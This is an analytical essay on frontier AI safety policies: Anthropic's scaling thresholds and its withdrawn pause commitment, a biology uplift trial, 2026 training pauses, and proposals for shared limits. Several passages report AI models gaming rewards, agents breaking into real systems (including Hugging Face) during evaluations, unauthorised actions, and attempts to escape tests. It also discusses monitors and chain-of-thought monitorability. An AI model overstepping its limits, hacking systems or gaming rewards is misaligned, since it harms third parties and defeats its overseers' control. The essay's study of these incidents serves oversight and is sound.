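Karnofsky is less positive about security. The policy led to more security work, but much of it went into a few measures, such as limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems, and people were confused about what the standard required. He is also unsure whether preventing jailbreaks on this one subject was worth so much of the company's attention.

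Karnofsky helped invent these policies and works for Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. Some other developers also introduced classifiers against biological weapons, which suggests that Anthropic might eventually have done so without its policy, though those developers may have been responding to similar frameworks of their own. Karnofsky's account is fairly convincing because he describes in detail how the policy changed people's work and reports where it went badly. His account is evidence that the trigger produced safeguards, but not that the safeguards have stopped an attack.

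### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had looked for better evidence, including by supporting a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished.

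Quick tests become less informative as models improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a weapon, and that any model able to do so would pass the test. If only 5% of harmless models also pass, then passing raises the chance that the model is dangerous to 69%. But if 90% of harmless models pass because of general progress, passing raises the chance to only 11%. Failing would still show that a model is harmless, but the best models no longer fail these tests.

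Harder questions would still test knowledge, and making a weapon also takes practical skill. Researchers have to watch novices work to find out whether a model can make up for their lack of skill.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that resembles Karnofsky's laboratory version. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a type of virus not known to cause disease.

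The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. All of them had four hours of training in using AI beforehand, as well as safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

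The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

Some of the other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, though this difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they added after seeing the results, they estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

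The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues think novices may not know enough to recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it.

The trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A government would want to know if AI had doubled the number of people who could make a virus, but by a standard calculation, researchers would need at least 500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

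The trial also left out parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They consulted their funders, including the industry body Frontier Model Forum, about parts of the design but kept control of it.

From the first day, the AI group could use Claude Opus 4, the model that had prompted Anthropic to activate ASL-3 a month earlier. The trial is therefore a rough check on that decision, although participants could also use other companies' models. It didn't show that the models gave novices dangerous help or rule out moderate help, so seeing the results in advance would have left Anthropic about as uncertain. By the time the paper came out, almost eight months after the first session, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

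### The higher threshold in 2026

During 2026 Anthropic treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1, so attention moved to CB-2. Under Anthropic's policy, the test for CB-2 is whether a well-funded team with recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a weapon at least as destructive as Covid-19. A trial with novices can't settle whether a model has crossed this threshold, because novices have much less expertise than such a team.

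In June Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, which at first blocked almost all questions about biology, including harmless ones. In August it described an update that reduced the safeguards' interventions in biology by about 85%. In September it decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

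Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with this conclusion and quoted some of the test results behind it. Participants used the model on a scenario about either rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored more than 3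 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still had poor judgement about which technical details mattered and how original its ideas were.

These results show why a threshold needs a number. The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the other, while the feasibility scores stayed low. A trigger based on time saved might have fired in November, but one based on feasibility would not have. Mowshowitz asks what higher score would have led Anthropic to a different conclusion. Unless the company answers that in advance, it has to decide which results matter most after seeing them.

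Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. He notes that each model does slightly better than the last, and he expects someone will eventually find a way around the remaining weaknesses. If poor judgement is what mainly limits these models, a user who supplies better judgement, or a new technique that improves the model's own, could make a model much more dangerous with little change in its other scores. He still thinks it unlikely that the latest small improvement crossed the threshold.

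Anthropic's policy guards against one kind of moving baseline by comparing a team using the new model with a team that has only the best AI of 2023. Help that people have since come to take for granted therefore still counts. But a fixed baseline doesn't determine how much help is too much. Some critics have proposed intermediate warning levels, each with a stated response, so that partial evidence of danger would lead to partial precautions. Under the current rule, by contrast, any important skill that a model lacks is a reason to say it hasn't crossed the threshold.

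Similar doubts apply to the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. In November Mowshowitz disagreed with the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a related threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

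### What an ambiguous crossing achieved

Anthropic presents the activation of ASL-3 as a success for precaution under doubt, since it introduced the safeguards without waiting for proof and at what it considers a reasonable cost. That seems right, but the low cost made this an easy test. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that reaching the higher thresholds in the old policy would have led to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company can act on that incentive without saying anything clearly false.

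Anthropic's approach to CB-2 has been less strict. Under the rule it applied in 2025, a model needed stronger safeguards unless the company had shown that the model was far enough below the threshold. A "much less clear judgment" about Mythos 5 would probably have failed that test. In 2026 Anthropic declared that the model had not crossed the threshold, and separately chose to block most biology questions in the public version. The block was a substantial precaution that inconvenienced many legitimate users. But because the company chose it for that release, it could relax the restriction without showing that it had met a condition set in advance.

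Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case. Its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks, but they did so within months of Anthropic's first policy, long before any model came near the threshold. The activation itself seems to have persuaded few people outside the company.

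Governments might have resisted costly rules even if a model had unmistakably crossed a threshold. Anthropic also blames a political climate that had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth over safety. Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that people would always be able to dispute the signs of dangerous AI. So far, outsiders have fit that prediction better than the company that had made a promise.

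Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to be early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world. One company can set its threshold early because only its own staff have to accept the evidence. Rivals and governments haven't promised to act at that threshold, and they can easily dispute an early warning. They would be easier to persuade if they had agreed beforehand on what evidence would be enough, which proposals for common limits also have to specify. If every frontier developer had adopted Anthropic's 2025 rule, each would have had to act once it could no longer show its model was safe enough, even if nobody could prove the model was dangerous.

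## Why Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

Anthropic could afford the safeguards it activated in May 2025. It had also promised to hold its models back if it couldn't provide the safeguards they needed, and holding them back might have cost it far more. It withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### What changed in the policy

In September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. It restated this commitment in October 2024 and kept the same wording in the May 2025 version of its policy. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic explained that it could not commit to its strictest requirements on its own, and turned them into recommendations for the whole industry.

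Anthropic now sets out its own plans in a roadmap of public goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. One goal was to become at least as good at getting past its weapons classifiers as all the outsiders it pays to try. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether to proceed. If their case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

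Outside reviewers can criticise these reports but can't stop a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. This verdict already allowed for changes that METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

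The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic must match their precautions before it proceeds.

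Neither rule applies when a careless rival is close behind, and that may be common. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Revisions since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. It later allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. The July version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

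Anthropic has changed its threshold for a highly capable model more than once, which also changes when it must delay. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI can do, not researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in one year, since two normal years give 9 × 9.

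In July the company added that the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Suppose progress would fall from 9 units a year to 3 without AI, but AI keeps it at 9. AI has then more than doubled the rate, yet the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and it wants to detect runaway acceleration. That reasoning is coherent, but the rule would not detect a growing dependence on AI if other sources of progress declined at the same time.

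On 26 May Anthropic also rewrote CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. The new version lowered the required damage to about that of Covid-19 but required more help from the model, which now had to replace a scarce specialist. Weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the new threshold. It is unclear whether the model would have met the old one.

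### The reasons for withdrawing

Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before it took effect. One reason was that the company probably couldn't meet the existing policy's highest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have a similar effect. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

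Anthropic expected that if it paused, less careful companies would continue and set the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky added that some rivals would treat a pause by one company as an opportunity. He also thought regulation might be easier to achieve if the company asking for it was ahead of its rivals, because its request would be more credible.

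The old policy also made it harder to admit that a model was dangerous. By the cost-loss rule, a pause that costs 40 and averts a loss of 100 is worthwhile only once the danger is 40% likely. Suppose the company's honest estimate is 20%. Under the old policy, it couldn't publish that figure and carry on, because it had promised to keep the risk acceptably low, so its staff would be under pressure to find a lower number. Karnofsky believes the requirements were already harming the company's assessment of risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish the 20% and explain why it is proceeding, but it is no longer obliged to do anything about the risk.

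Karnofsky's last reason was that he couldn't specify in advance when pausing alone would be a good idea, because that would depend on the political climate and on whom the evidence could persuade. He thought it might be right in some future circumstances, but the document in which he describes them is private, so outsiders can't hold the company to it.

### Why an early promise might not have helped

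Karnofsky predicted that pausing alone would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would probably help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. His prediction counts against the idea that committing early makes caution less embarrassing. Anthropic had publicly promised to pause more than two years earlier, well before its models were close to the threshold. If Karnofsky is right, that promise would have done little to make a pause less embarrassing.

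Anthropic probably withdrew its commitment to pause because it had to judge for itself whether a model had crossed the threshold. When a fire alarm rings in a smoky room, everyone hears it, so people who promised to leave reveal nothing new about themselves by going. Anthropic would have had to announce that a model was dangerous based on its own ambiguous tests, and anyone who already thought the company was too fearful could have dismissed the announcement as more evidence of that. The promise would have made it less embarrassing to pause after announcing that a model had crossed the threshold, but no less embarrassing to make the announcement.

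The promise would also have spared Anthropic embarrassment only among people who knew about it and thought it reasonable. Many politicians and investors had probably paid little attention to a company policy from 2023. An early commitment therefore protects a company from embarrassment best when its audience has accepted both the rule and the indicator, and when someone other than the company measures the indicator.

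### The case against the change

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic never really made a commitment. A company that can change its rule at any time will pause only if its leaders think pausing is a good idea, because otherwise they will change the rule. He thinks Anthropic should have described the policy as an internal document, published for transparency, that it did not promise to follow.

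Habryka also says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and never suggested that it depended on other companies adopting similar rules. Another critic wrote that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky accepts that such reports are probably partly true, but he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen and couldn't recall encountering this himself. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the old text clearly stated when the company would pause, and that whether the company might later change the text was a separate question. His reply defends the wording, but Habryka objects to the company's power to change it.

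Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked, since the revision took a year of hard work. The board must approve changes, and the company publishes each new version with a record of what changed. These procedures make the policy somewhat harder to change, but everyone who must approve a change belongs to the company or its governing bodies, and Anthropic still withdrew its most important promise.

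Other critics disputed the argument about rivals. One pointed out that a company stops being cautious when it speeds up to keep pace with a reckless competitor. Others thought Anthropic treated the lack of political support as fixed, when it could have campaigned publicly for a general slowdown. They also noted that the company's leaders stood to become very rich. Karnofsky shares that financial interest through his wife, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. This is a reason to examine his arguments carefully, though it doesn't show they are wrong.

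Critics also objected that Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching the thresholds where it would have been hard to keep, so nobody learned whether the company would have kept its word. Anthropic says the timing was deliberate. If its leaders already knew they wouldn't pause, it was better to say so while others still had time to plan. This reasoning resembles Strotz's advice to choose the best plan one will actually follow. But critics can reply that the original plan existed because companies would be tempted to abandon it.

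Trust matters more under the new policy, because outsiders depend on what Anthropic chooses to tell them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to be sceptical of the risk reports. He found that the August 2026 report revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. His moderately positive verdict assumes that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

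GovAI takes a position between Anthropic and its harshest critics. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than maintaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values the roadmap and risk reports, although both still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. It worries most that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything comparable.

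GovAI's comparison would be right if the old promise had been empty, but the promise had already led Anthropic to build better safeguards, so it had some value even if the company would never have paused for long. Anthropic hopes that public goals will have the same effect. It met its red-teaming goal early, which is encouraging, but that goal didn't require the company to delay a model.

### Escape clauses in other frameworks

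In defence of the change, Karnofsky points out that the original proposals allowed exceptions, and he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's 2023 introductory post explained how a developer could continue if others were rushing ahead. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, and in 2024 Anthropic added a broader clause about other developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind included their own versions of this clause in 2025.

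| Proposal or framework | When the developer may relax its rules | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Others are creating unacceptable risks, and it has tried other ways to prevent them | Tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own development is no longer safe |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | A company that doesn't follow the commitments is close to building more capable models | Nothing specified in the clause |
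| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Nothing specified in the clause |

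OpenAI's condition is the easiest for outsiders to check, because they can see when a rival releases a model, though they may struggle to judge its safeguards. Karnofsky's condition is much harder to check, since a company may not know what its rivals are building. Companies would be most reluctant to invoke METR's version, because few chief executives would want to tell a government that their own company was creating an immediate risk of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's clause is so broad that almost any difference between companies could satisfy it.

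The exceptions support Karnofsky's claim that the founders of these policies never expected companies to pause under all circumstances. But a commitment to pause with an exception is still much stronger than no commitment. METR's proposal required a developer to pause unless it could show that the exception applied, in which case it had to admit publicly what it was doing. Under the new policy, Anthropic may continue unless one of two narrow conditions is met.

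Anthropic could have kept its old policy until it needed the exception. Karnofsky says this wouldn't obviously have been wrong, but he thought the old requirements were distorting the company's work every day. He also now thinks METR's wording overstated how clearly tests would reveal danger. The new policy keeps part of the old disclosure requirement. If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry high and proceeds partly because of its rivals, it must explain how its precautions compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation.

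### The slowdowns of 2026

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, it and OpenAI each paused some training. Much of the paused training was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Preset thresholds triggered only some of the pauses.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model without strict enough security | Until the work met the new requirements | Preset threshold |
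| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Security incident |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Incident and threshold |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Up to several weeks, and longer for some training | Security incidents |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | The company's own judgement |
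| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improved | Classifiers below its standard |

The clearest case of a working trigger was OpenAI's response to Astra. OpenAI's framework calls a model's cyber abilities "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. One day after concluding that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, OpenAI announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow the release. As with Anthropic's decision in 2025, doubt about whether the model had reached the threshold was enough to trigger stronger safeguards.

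On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. This was 25 days after OpenAI began to suspect that the model had crossed the threshold. The trigger delayed the model and led to better protections, but it didn't test whether the company would accept a much longer delay.

OpenAI paused for two weeks because its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the Astra threshold as reasons for slowing down, but the later account links the two-week pause specifically to the incident.

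Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside testing environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during another test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the resulting pauses. Most of the company's reinforcement learning had resumed by then, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

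Anthropic had also slowed some work before these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and flagged faults in over 10% of the environments in use. Both actions responded to warning signs, but Anthropic didn't say that a preset threshold had triggered either one.

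The November delay applied to pretraining, the first stage of training. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger security for the next model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's release. But he also quoted Amodei on a separate pause in releases, which was to last until the company improved its misuse classifiers.

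These pauses support Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic could still choose caution without having promised it. They also provide a small test of his prediction about the company looking over-alarmist. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, so the delay doesn't seem to have made the company look deluded to investors. However, they may have been reacting to something else, such as weekend rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption, and the six-week delay was far shorter than the pause Karnofsky had in mind.

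By November, caution had probably become more respectable for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's old promise. AI agents were publicly known to have broken into real systems, OpenAI had already paused, and over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for a way to slow development. This resembles the gradual process Grace described. Its weakness is that much of the change came only after models had caused security breaches.

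Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but objected that they were "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify. The November delay illustrates his concern. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, but Amodei's announcement didn't say what progress would be enough. By contrast, when the company moved engineers to security work in the spring, it set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job.

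Amodei has also made a much broader promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise specifies a response but no indicator that anyone else can observe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about AI more than he argues for it, so outsiders have little idea what would change his mind.

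The summer's incidents did lead to some precise triggers on a smaller scale. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Each pause affects only one task, so a false alarm causes little disruption. The greater burden is monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

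## Proposals for triggers shared by all leading AI developers

Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause partly because it expected less careful rivals to keep going if it paused. A shared trigger addresses this by having each company promise to slow down if a sign of danger appears and the other companies slow down too. People at Anthropic and OpenAI called for something like this in 2026, but by early December the companies had not agreed on a limit.

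### Why a promise can depend on rivals

Suppose two companies, A and B, are nearing a dangerous level of AI, and each can either pause or race. Each cell in this table of invented payoffs lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A company that pauses alone gets the worst result, because it loses customers and staff to a rival that may cause a catastrophe anyway. Both companies would rather pause together than race, but neither can be sure the other will pause. If the outcome is worth 4 to company A when both pause, 3 when only company B pauses, 2 when both race and 0 when A pauses alone, A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that it thinks B will pause. Pausing is worth 4*p* to A on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies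 with these payoffs that are each 60% sure the other will pause will therefore both race.

Verification lowers how confident each company must be that the other will pause. Suppose that if one company secretly raced, inspectors would catch it a quarter of the way through the planned pause, and the other company would then start racing too. The company that kept its word would get 0 for a quarter of the time and 2 for the rest, an average of 1.5. The company that cheated would average 2.25. By the same calculation as before, A should now pause if it thinks B is more than 22% likely to pause.

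The table leaves out companies that, as Karnofsky warned, would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. For such a company, racing while the other pauses might be worth 5, more than the 4 it would get from a joint pause. It does better by racing, whatever the other company does, so others can't rely on its promise to pause unless somebody checks. If inspectors would catch it after a quarter of the period, cheating would bring only 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.75, which is less than 4, so it should keep its promise.

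This reasoning fails if a short lead is decisive. A company might value racing alone at 12 if it expected a few months' head start to give it AI that rapidly improves itself. Cheating would then bring 4.5. Inspectors also can't help with a company that doesn't believe in the danger, because it would see little benefit in a joint pause.

The problem gets harder with more companies. If a company has five rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all five pause is 59%.

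Another gap in promises of the form "we will pause if you do" is that two companies can both make one and keep racing without breaking it. They need a signal to stop at the same time, which a threshold on an indicator that both can see would provide.

### What the companies promised and what they asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did so. This has the form of the conditional promise in the table, but stating an expectation isn't quite making a promise. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking for a way to slow development. They couldn't commit their employers, but a manager who later proposed slowing down could point to colleagues who had already asked for a way to do it.

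In September, Anthropic's chief executive published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He made one promise on the company's behalf, to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. In the rest of the plan, he asked governments to require the same access at other frontier companies, and asked companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

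Amodei asked in September for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also worried him, and he thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

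In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. The essay also contained a new promise, reported by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. The company calls the wait experimental, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that it could grow over time. For the law, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

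A 90-day wait would slow development much more than a 14-day wait. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build its next model once it can use the current one. With no wait, it could produce about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce this to 3.5, and a 90-day wait to two. The same wait has a larger effect when development is faster. If AI cut the building time to ten days, the company could produce 36 generations a year with no wait, 15 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. These figures exaggerate the effect, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

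Anthropic's own promises in these essays apply whatever its rivals do, and they are much smaller than what it asks of everyone. This may be because, as the payoff table shows, a company acting alone can't promise as much without falling behind. A less charitable explanation is that a company risks little by asking for a strict law when nobody expects it to pass soon.

Amodei also hopes to change rivals' behaviour without any agreement, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. In the table, this would raise the payoff for being cautious alone. Amodei admits that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the approach isn't worth that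 drawback, because Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards safety practices he considers inadequate.

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made the proposal closest to a full trigger commitment. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow.

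*OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes the essay as at least partly a response to the news, two days earlier, that an Anthropic mathematician had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many researchers took the proof as a sign that AI would soon greatly improve AI itself.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", do the same for every other token in a test text, and calculate

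loss = average of −ln(probability of the token that came next)

A token that the model gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, while one it gave 10% adds 2.30, so a better predictor has a lower loss. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

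OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). For models since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has used some of its own code as the test text and kept that code out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives several of the losses, and the other columns can be calculated from these.

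| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki's window | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | about 50% |

These increases are small for such large differences in ability. The typical probability rose by about ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and a model that could solve open problems in mathematics.

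Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them. This is an argument for basing triggers on loss, which reflects a more general ability than a test that detects only biology knowledge. But because the capabilities are unknown, nobody can justify a limit by pointing to a particular harm. Yudkowsky commented that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A company that had to stop at 0.70 could reasonably ask why reaching 0.69 would be dangerous.

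The best argument for a limit on loss is that lower loss may make models harder to monitor. Many safety checks rely on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects evidence that models with a lower pretraining loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. Their developers would then see less of how they reached a result. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to get worse in the same way, and his example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. A limit on loss is therefore directly connected to what developers would have to achieve before crossing it.

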